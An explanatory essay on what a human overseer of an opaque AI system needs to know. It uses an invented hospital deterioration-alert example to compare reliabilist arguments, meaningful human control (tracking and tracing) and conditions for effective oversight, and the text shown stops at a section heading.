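# What a human overseer needs to know about an opaque AI system

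## What it means to oversee a system one cannot see into

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means making a person, the overseer, responsible for watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. It matters in hospitals, hiring, air traffic control and warfare, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that their users can see the outputs but not why the system produced one output rather than another. If an opaque system gives good results, does its overseer need to know which part of it produced them?

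Imagine a hospital ward with an automated alert system. Bedside sensors send each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level to a risk model, a program that developers built from past patients' records. The model scores the chance that the patient will get dangerously worse within six hours. A language model uses the score and the recent notes to write a two-line summary for the screen at the nurses' station. When the score passes a threshold, the system pages the doctor on call. The nurse on duty can cancel the page, or page the doctor herself if the system doesn't. After a year, fewer patients die on the ward than before, and the staff like the alert system.

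Then one night a patient collapses and no doctor has come. Any of four failures could have caused this, and they would look the same from the bedside. A sensor clip may have slipped. The risk model may work poorly for patients on beta blockers, which slow the pulse and so hide one sign of trouble. The language model may have left a worrying number out of the summary, leading the nurse to cancel a page she should have let through. Or the summary may have been fine, and the nurse cancelled the page anyway at the end of a long shift.

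### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe a human's role in an automated process as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined the terms for armed robots. With a human in the loop, the robot attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks without human input. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an article on AI in the US Department of Defense, still explains the terms in much the same way and notes that people feel reassured when they find a place for themselves in or on the loop. That reassurance can mislead, because a person on the loop may supervise a weapon too little to matter, and Human Rights Watch already counted such a weapon as fully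 autonomous in 2012.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop. The nurse in the invented ward is on the loop because the page goes out unless she cancels it. She would be in the loop if the system had to wait for her approval, and out of it if the page were hidden from her. The test applies to one decision process at a time, so the same nurse may be on the loop for pages and in the loop for a change of medication that needs her signature.

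Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone with the preparation and position to monitor a process and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A nurse who clicked "approve" on every page without looking would be in the loop but would not be an overseer. Baum and Laux also define oversight as on-the-loop work. This is a proposal about usage, and they acknowledge that European legal writing often treats a human presence in the decision chain as oversight. Under either usage, the labels describe what the person can stop but don't specify what she has to know.

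### Opaque to whom, and why

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. A company or state hides how its system works to protect a trade secret or to keep people from gaming it. The second is lack of skill, because most people never learn to read code. The third is scale and complexity. A machine-learning model combines so many quantities, in ways that suit the mathematics and do not resemble human reasoning, that even a trained person with full access cannot follow it.

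Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or an expert adviser makes up for missing skill, but neither helps much with scale. All three problems could be present on the ward. The vendor keeps the risk model's design secret, the nurse could not understand the design if the vendor published it, and the vendor's own engineers could not explain why tonight's score was 31.

Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a system is always opaque to someone in particular. He takes his definition from Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. Which elements matter depends on the person's job. In Zednik's example of a bank's system for judging loan risk, the teller has to know the format for a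 date of birth, the loan officer has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk, and a regulator has to find out whether the system has learned to count a foreign birthplace against applicants. It is mainly the engineers who need to know how the system gets from input to output and where in the hardware it does so, while several of the others need to understand the system by looking at the world its data came from.

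Zednik rejects the view, which he finds in work by John Zerilli and colleagues, that opacity prevents only engineers from doing their jobs. Part of this disagreement is about words, since the fact the teller lacks is in the user manual, and nobody thinks tellers should do without the manual. The regulator is the harder case, because a bias against the foreign-born may be invisible in any single output.

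### What counts as a component

Asking which part produced a result presupposes some idea of what a part is. On the ward the word could refer to things at several levels:

- a stage in the chain, meaning the sensor feed, the risk model, the language model or the nurse;
- one agent among several, if the hospital later adds AI programs that hand work to one another;
- an input feature, such as tonight's pulse reading as against tonight's oxygen level;
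- the training data, here the records of past patients;
- an internal part of one model: a neuron (a small calculating unit), a layer of neurons, or a circuit, which is a sub-network within the model.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) observes that separate research communities formed around input features, training data and internal parts, although all three use similar techniques, such as changing a part and measuring what happens to the output. The paper uses "component" only for the internal parts, but an overseer needs a wider sense of the word that includes the sensors and the nurse.

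Explanations at different levels can all be true at the same time. The missed collapse could be due to the pulse reading, to a shortage of patients on beta blockers in the training records and to a cluster of neurons that gives the pulse great weight. Several of these levels have formal measures of attribution, or how much each component contributed to an outcome, but attribution can stop short of identifying a cause. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a single prediction among its input features, warns that most of them measure association relative to a chosen reference. The methods can answer a causal question, such as whether changing the pulse reading would have changed the score, only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

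### Five tasks, and the knowledge each one takes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring a system, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, with the work divided among several people. In its example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist corrects single reports while a clinical safety officer watches for trends across many. Oversight involves five tasks, whoever does them: noticing that something is wrong, choosing an intervention, locating the cause, preventing a repeat and answering for the outcome.

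To notice trouble, the nurse has to know what a deteriorating patient looks like and how the alert usually behaves. The score itself gives her little to check. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, written for the research lab of the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) distinguishes understanding an output from evaluating it. The nurse can learn what a score of 31 means, but to judge whether it is right she would usually have to redo the inference that produced it, so she has to look at the patient instead. Long use of such a system may weaken that independent check. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of danger has come to follow the system's predictions, and who relies on that sense even when overriding the system.

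People can often choose what to do without a diagnosis. Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that, before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident to know which procedures to follow. Under the guidelines that the industry wrote afterwards, operators act on symptoms, such as a falling water level, whatever the cause. The nurse can do the same, because a grey, breathless patient needs a doctor whether the clip slipped or the risk model was wrong.

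*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar standard. The overseer must know enough to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it, but need not know more. The overseer also needs the power to act, enough self-control to stay attentive and follow through, and the intention to do the job. But acting on symptoms works best where one remedy serves many causes. If the language model has been dropping numbers from its summaries, the nurse should trust the score and ignore the text; if a sensor is faulty, she should trust neither. A rough idea of which stage has failed therefore changes what she should do.

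Locating the cause with any precision requires records of the raw readings, the score, the text shown on the screen and the time of the cancellation, as well as someone who can interpret them. A nurse with other patients to see doesn't have the time and probably doesn't have access to the records, so the hospital's technicians and the vendor's engineers do this work.

To prevent a repeat, the hospital needs to know what happened on many nights. It can fix one slipped clip by replacing it, but forty missed collapses among patients on beta blockers mean something is wrong with the alert. The hospital can act on that pattern alone, without knowing what went wrong inside the risk model. Gaube and colleagues describe, for example, a governance committee that limits an AI tool to certain patient groups and a clinical lead who suspends it for the affected conditions. Repairing the model so that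 the excluded patients can have the alert back would require knowing much more.

### Answering for the outcome

What someone must know to answer for the collapse depends on the kind of answer. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. On the ward, the actor might be the hospital's management and the forum a health inspectorate. The political scientist Johan P. Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts establishing facts and assigning causality as part of accountability. But the managers would not need to understand the risk model to give a fair account of why they bought the alert, how they tested it and who chose the threshold.

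Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, under most theories this depends on whether the person had a causal connection to the event, knew enough about the situation and acted with some autonomy. They add that under one influential theory of meaningful human control, it also depends on whether the system responds to human reasons and whether its actions trace back to a person who understood it. A nurse who cancelled a page because the summary read "stable" may not have known enough. If everyone else involved also lacked knowledge or control, the collapse falls into a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be blamed.

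Legal liability, the duty to pay or face punishment, does not always require blame. Many legal systems make an employer pay for its staff's negligence and a manufacturer pay for a defective product, even where no manager or engineer behaved badly. But compensation is not always enough. Human Rights Watch found it difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable for unlawful killings by autonomous weapons, and nobody can punish a robot.

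A patient's family or an inspector who asks for openness about the alert may want an explanation of why this patient's score was 31 on this night. They may instead want transparency about the system's purpose, data, design and measured performance, which a vendor can provide without explaining any single score. Barot lists what a developer can pass on, including known limitations, the tests before release, the margins of error and the tasks on which the system does worse. For the nurse, a warning that the alert often misses patients on beta blockers may be more useful than an explanation of tonight's score. Explanations can also be wrong when the output is right. Barot cites work by Jin and colleagues (2024) on a model that diagnosed clinical cases with high accuracy, sometimes above that of physicians, but often misread the medical images on which its stated reasoning relied.

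### Four answers

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have given four main answers to the question of whether a supervisor needs to know which part produced the good results.

- Proven reliability is enough: a supervisor with sound evidence that the system gives right outputs under its conditions of use can do without an account of what produced them.
- Control and responsibility require understanding: a person who cannot grasp how the system comes to act, or connect its actions to human decisions, does not control it and cannot fairly answer for it.
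- The people whom a decision affects have a claim to reasons that they can understand and contest, however good the system's record, and the person who reviews the decision must be able to give them.
- The human's role should change: people are bad at watching machines, so institutions should redesign the job and the system around it before they ask one supervisor to know more.

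## The case that proven reliability is enough

The best-known defence of the view that an overseer needs only sound evidence of reliability comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should put tested accuracy before explainability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications, describes a "reliabilist" camp that formed around London's work and an opposing camp around Luciano Floridi, who wants to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics. The review found no consensus and no movement towards one over the years.

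### Medicine without mechanisms

London starts from an old ideal of expertise, in which experts get results and can explain what causes them. Structural engineers come close to this ideal. They know how loads and materials behave, can calculate whether a bridge will stand, and can tell a client why a pillar has to stay. Their explanations are good evidence because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter.

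Doctors commonly relied on treatments and judgments they could not fully explain even before computers made medicine more opaque. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Clinicians who adjust a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often rely on associations they could not spell out.

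London then argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The investigators stopped it early because those people were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than the comparison group. London concludes that a good trial is better evidence than a good theory where causal knowledge is patchy. If a hospital rejects a more accurate system because nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of a benefit that offsets the risk.

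*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes the same comparison with drugs. A physician may know nothing about the trials behind a prescription and still have good reason to trust it, because a regulator approved the drug and other experts keep it under scrutiny. But this reasoning holds only if somebody ran the trials. The article also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI medical devices as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor using an AI device in 2021 could therefore easily have lacked both an explanation and the proof of reliability that London would accept instead.

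London also answers a well-known counterexample. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question, and that hospitals should therefore use a system only for decisions on which it has been tested. This is sound advice, but someone first has to notice that the two questions differ, and comparing the predictions with recorded deaths would not have revealed the difference.

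### What counts as proof of reliability

The most detailed account of proof of reliability is computational reliabilism, which the philosopher Juan Durán first developed for computer simulations. It builds on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. On this view, someone with good eyesight can know there is a tree outside without knowing how the retina works.

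Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can say how it arrived at the figure. The formal version compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable process that was right before by luck)

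This standard explains why a lucky streak is not enough, but it sets no minimum level of reliability. A system that gave the right dose six times in ten would pass if the alternative were a coin toss.

To tell a reliable system from a lucky one, Durán and Jongsma look for reliability indicators, which are features of how people built, tested and used the system that support trust in its outputs. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, sorts them into three types:

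- **Technical performance** covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and faults, and checks of the outputs against real cases.
- **Scientific practice** covers how well the system incorporates accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
- **Social scrutiny** covers the debates in which other people try to replicate the results, dispute them and decide which errors are tolerable.

The indicators can also count against a system. Durán's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism. Scrutiny can narrow a claim without overturning it. After the system BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against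 viruses. The developers largely accepted the concern, and research on the drug continued.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as a frequentist theory, based on how often a system is right. Durán prefers to define reliability as a propensity, meaning how the system would perform across an appropriate range of cases. The distinction matters to an overseer because a good record from a year of nights on the ward covers only the patients who came in, while a propensity also covers patients the system has not yet seen.

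### The face classifier

Durán's main test case is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which means it would correctly rank a pair of photographs, one from each group, about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence that the first result did not come from overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training examples.

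Durán nevertheless judges the classifier unreliable. It does well on some technical indicators, but its two categories have no connection to research on crime, and what counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions that a photograph can't show. Examining its inner workings wouldn't make it reliable, because they show only how the network arrived at a label. A simpler problem is that the labels recorded convictions and police searches, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the network could predict those.

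So computational reliabilism requires much more than a good score. But the face classifier was easy to judge because photographs were its only input and everyone could see what it relied on. If a risk model draws on hundreds of readings, experts can't judge whether it relies on sensible ones until they know which ones drive the score. Durán and Jongsma partly concede this. They say their theory doesn't require insight into a system's inner workings, but they later list such insight among the reliability indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient.

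### What people want an explanation for

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people want interpretable systems as a means to other ends and overlook different ways of reaching them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes Krishnan's replies to three problems that explanations are meant to solve.

A decision-maker seems to need the system's reasons to justify relying on its output. Krishnan answers, much as Durán and Jongsma do, that a sufficiently reliable process is justification enough. An account of how a network reached its output may not supply reasons anyway. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked to justify an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be true and complete without showing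 that the answer was good.

Another concern is discrimination, since an opaque system might treat some groups worse without anyone noticing. Krishnan replies that investigators can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and that developers can reduce it with techniques that work on opaque models. For Zednik's bank regulator, a higher refusal rate among foreign-born applicants would not be enough to prove discrimination, because the groups may also differ in income. But the regulator could resubmit the same applications with only the birthplace changed, without looking inside the model. This approach finds only the differences that somebody thought to look for. If the hospital's audit leaves out medication, its average results will not reveal the alert's failures among patients on beta blockers.

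The last problem is reconciliation, or how to combine a person's judgment with the machine's when they disagree. Krishnan suggests it is enough to know which features the system used. The nurse knows that the risk model receives only the sensor readings. If she sees that a patient has turned grey, she has evidence the model lacked, and so a reason to page the doctor whatever the score. Buijsman doubts that this will work, because in experiments, showing people how much each feature mattered has done little to improve their decisions. But those experiments tested explanations of single outputs. A list of what the model receives is simpler, and the nurse could learn it once, during training.

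Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that a general demand for explanations would make AI redundant. He reasons that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and if we know that, ordinary automation could apply them. But a person can judge an explanation without knowing every acceptable consideration. A loan officer may recognise that a foreign birthplace is a bad reason to refuse a loan without being able to write a complete rule for good lending.

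### Explanations fitted afterwards

Even someone who wants an explanation may not get a true one. Babic and colleagues distinguish interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, from what engineers usually call explainable AI, where an opaque model makes the predictions and developers fit a second, simpler model to those predictions. The user sees the second model, or a list of the features it weights most heavily. The two models must differ somewhere, because a simple model that copied the opaque one perfectly would make it unnecessary.

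The user may therefore come away with what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false sense of knowing how the system works. The explanation may also change sharply when a few pixels of an image change, and a doctor may combine it with prior beliefs into a convincing but wrong story. When a system has several opaque components, an investigator has to combine several partial, approximate explanations. On the ward, that would mean one approximation for the risk model and another for the language model, and the two together might not explain the missed page.

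Durán and Jongsma make a related point about trust. If an explanatory program displays a heatmap of what mattered to a diagnostic algorithm, the doctor now needs a reason to believe the heatmap. This is a good reason to test explanations before relying on them, but it doesn't prove they are useless. Babic and colleagues themselves accept that researchers can use approximations to generate hypotheses and then test them.

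The criticism also doesn't apply to models that people can read from the start. The 2025 review argues against requiring those too, because explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can't be better than the best one overall. That is true, but a hospital chooses among the systems that developers have built, and studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability in those. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for scarce resources. If a system's predictions of kidney damage are used to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules that people can know in advance.

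### The double standard

Defenders of opaque systems often add that people explain themselves badly too. London notes that many rationalisations may fit a single decision afterwards, and none of them has to reveal why the person made it. Durán and Jongsma cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions, and point out that physicians are accountable for using MRI scanners they could not fully explain. The 2025 review suggests there may be a double standard, since doctors treat idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause, and scholars do not question whether those patients can give informed consent.

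In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. Buijsman instead argues that other people can judge whether the reasons a person gives are good ones, even though the explanation may be an imperfect record of what went on in that person's head. If the nurse says she cancelled the page because the summary read "stable", a colleague can check the summary and ask whether that was reason enough.

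Scale is another difference. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while one nurse's misjudgement usually affects only her ward. But investigators can also run the model on ten thousand past cases, which they can't do with the nurse. So machines may well deserve closer scrutiny than people, but much of that scrutiny could come from testing.

### From believing an output to acting on it

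Computational reliabilism is a theory about when to believe an output, and Durán and Jongsma say that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, so its reliability can't settle whether to treat the baby immediately.

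Buijsman reads the wider case for reliability as a moral argument, though he acknowledges that its defenders don't frame it that way. He compares it to what the political philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but a verdict is justified if the court consistently followed a procedure that usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. By the same reasoning, a hospital could justify using the alert even to a patient whom the alert missed, if the alert served patients well enough overall.

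The claim that a doctor may believe what the system reports because it is usually right is epistemic. The claim that the doctor may therefore use it on people is moral, and it needs further premises about how often the system must be right and what the people affected by its errors can demand. London supplies one such premise, the duty to prevent harm to patients, so Buijsman's reading fits him well. It fits Durán and Jongsma less well, since they decline to draw the moral conclusion. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning implicitly, which would make it easy to draw that conclusion without noticing.

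Rawls's idea also requires a standard for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure. The ward has one, because a patient either deteriorates within six hours or does not. The dialysis case has no such standard, since even a perfect prediction of kidney damage would not determine who should get the machine.

Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter, but mainly objects that they depend on the accuracy of the staff as well as the system. An accurate alert can't help patients if nurses cancel its correct pages, so the hospital has to measure the results of the system and its staff together. Reliabilists can agree with this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI, and proposes complementarity, in which the team does better than either would alone, as another reliability indicator.

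### What the overseer still has to know

On this view, the nurse doesn't need an explanation of tonight's score, but she and the hospital do need to know the system's conditions of valid use, which London compares to the indications for a drug. Developers should state the tasks and patients for which they have tested the system, find out where it stops being accurate, and compare it with standard care in trials. Success in one setting is weak evidence that a system will work in another. Durán writes that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' best judgment.

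The hospital also needs error rates for different groups of patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients deteriorate in a year, 100 of them on beta blockers, and that the alert catches 95% of the others but only half of those on beta blockers. A manager who saw only the overall rate of 90.5% would think the alert worked well, and the nurse would have no warning that it misses half of the deteriorating patients on beta blockers. Even group rates may hide rare but grave mistakes, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

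Evidence of reliability also goes out of date. Drift is a change in the patients, the equipment or the way people work that makes past tests a poor guide to current performance. The nurse may notice its first signs, such as more pages for patients who look well or more collapses without a page. The hospital has to keep records and repeat the tests to tell drift from a week of chance errors.

The same reasoning applies to the system's components. Last year's evidence covers only the components in place then, including the nurses. If the vendor replaces the language model, the hospital can no longer assume the old results hold. The nurse doesn't need to know which component produced the good results, but somebody has to know when a component has changed and whether anyone has tested the system since.

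## The case that control and responsibility require understanding

A hospital could run every test reliabilists want and still have nobody in control of the alert. The nurse might cancel pages because of a summary she can't check, while the managers assume the vendor is watching for faults. Philosophers who work on control and responsibility object to this arrangement even when the results are good. They hold that someone must understand an automated system well enough to answer for what it does, but they disagree about who that must be and how much they must understand.

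### From autonomous weapons to a general standard

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits a British campaign group, Article 36, with bringing it to prominence. From 2013 the group argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Supporters of the idea objected both to machines that use force with no human control and to a person simply pressing "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without knowing whether the attack is justified.

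Many governments that would not support a ban on autonomous weapons welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control". Abbink and colleagues explain that it left room for some autonomous functions, made sense to people without technical training and let diplomats avoid defining "autonomy". Governments have found it harder to agree on what the phrase requires. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports a consensus on the basics: the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, people should be able to intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. But the military discussions have not produced a clear way to apply the standard.

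### Control as responsiveness to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply the missing theory. They begin by asking when people control their own actions well enough to deserve praise or blame. They take their answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of guidance control.

Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, which means that across a broad enough range of situations it leads the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting and to act on them. The decision process of a man with severe agoraphobia fails this test if he sees someone in trouble in the street and knows that he ought to help, but can't leave the house. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means that the person has taken responsibility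 for it and knows that others may react to its effects with blame or gratitude. For example, people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin are still responsible for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

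### Tracking

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose P is the statement that a patient is about to deteriorate. A method tracks P if two things hold:

- if P were false, the method would not report P;
- if P were true, the method would report P.

Both conditions cover situations that have not yet happened, so a good record alone can't show that they hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of its wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it had learned to recognise the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

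A system must also track the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. If a dying patient on the ward has chosen comfort care and refused emergency treatment, an alert that summons the emergency doctor predicts the decline correctly but fails to respond to the most important reason, the patient's refusal. When a patient on beta blockers declines, the staff have good reason to want a page, but the alert doesn't detect the decline. The ward's death rate could fall even if both failures continued.

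This condition is closer to reliabilism than it first appears. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, which also covers cases a system has not yet encountered, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may satisfy the tracking condition imperfectly, above some reasonable threshold. A tester could expose the wolf classifier's flaw by showing it a husky in the snow, without examining its inner workings. People can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. If self-driving cars can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give the cars their own lanes, and the hospital could exclude patients on beta blockers from the alert and have nurses check them by hand.

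Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants, so it is under meaningful human control, and the commander is plainly guilty.

### Which reasons, and whose

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. They could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic law even when its driver would rather not. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the kind of reason is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as the rain itself. Engineers who tried to apply the condition had begun to define reasons as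 intentions and plans, which count as motivating reasons.

Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are about normative reasons. People with an irresistible addiction have motives for taking a drug, but they lack control because they can't respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. This distinction would matter on the ward if the vendor let the alert learn from cancelled pages. Tired nurses might cancel more pages at four in the morning, and the alert would learn to send fewer then. It would be tracking the nurses' motives, even though the patients would be just as ill.

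Some writers also use tracking to decide who is responsible, reasoning that a system is under the control of whoever's reasons it follows. Veluwenkamp points out that this works only if reasons belong to particular people. Classical utilitarians think a reason for one person to prevent a death is equally a reason for everyone else, so on their view tracking can't single anyone out. Veluwenkamp prefers to assign responsibility by the tracing condition alone. That seems right for the ward, where a patient's decline gives the nurse, the doctor and the vendor's engineers the same reason to want a page, and that shared reason doesn't show which of them should have known about the beta blockers.

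### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time and still deserve blame for the crash, because the driver chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, since responsibility for the outcome goes back to an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to chains of people and machines. A system meets their condition if at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it

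- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

This person need not be the operator. The nurse could know very little about the risk model if the hospital's clinical safety officer knew where the alert fails and accepted the duty to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot must check the cockpit before relying on it, but also has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed in their duty and the pilot could not have known, the one who failed may be responsible for a collision.

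The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility for the weapon but overestimate what it can do. No one satisfies the condition, even though no one intends any misuse. On the ward, the vendor's engineers might know that few of the training records came from patients on beta blockers, but regard the choice of patients as a medical matter. The medical director might take full responsibility for the alert without having heard of the problem. A clear warning from the engineers could fix this without explaining the model's internal workings.

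Tracing therefore requires less technical insight than one might expect, but it is demanding in other ways. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance of switching it off in time, the risk of enemy tampering and the training of its operators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures tell them to. They want better training, and they argue that designers have a duty to let users check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do.

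Reliabilists could accept much of this, since London also wants hospitals to know what a system can do and where it fails. But a reliabilist can be satisfied if the evidence exists and competent people keep reviewing it. The tracing condition also requires an identifiable person who understands the evidence, or could, and who expects to answer for the results.

Calvert writes that nobody has developed an explicit framework for meaningful human control in healthcare, because a support system always has a clear human controller. That controller is already less clear when an alert pages doctors by itself. The tracing condition also has a practical weakness, because during a night shift the alert could satisfy it through a safety officer who is at home asleep.

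### What the person on duty needs

Sterz and colleagues start with the person on duty. They define effective oversight by its purpose of reducing risk, which is also the purpose that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives it. In their account an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
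- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation in which she has to decide.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may fail this condition, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

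Sterz and colleagues claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. In their formula, effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires. That person is fully responsible for the result but is not an effective overseer, because their intentions are wrong.

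Epistemic access covers what the system is doing, what state it is in, which risks are present, how the overseer could intervene and what would happen if she did. Sterz and colleagues say only that she needs enough of it to reduce the risk, because a factory robot and an admissions system call for different knowledge. They list explanations as one aid among several. An overseer may also draw on practice with the system's past errors, expertise in the field, or software that picks out the cases most in need of review.

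By this standard, a nurse misled by the summary lacked epistemic access, and one too exhausted to pay attention lacked self-control. But the definition may excuse too much. If the nurse had skipped the training session on beta blockers, she would still have known too little that night, so she would be excused under a literal reading. Tracing handles this case better because her ignorance resulted from her own choice.

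### When nobody can fairly be blamed

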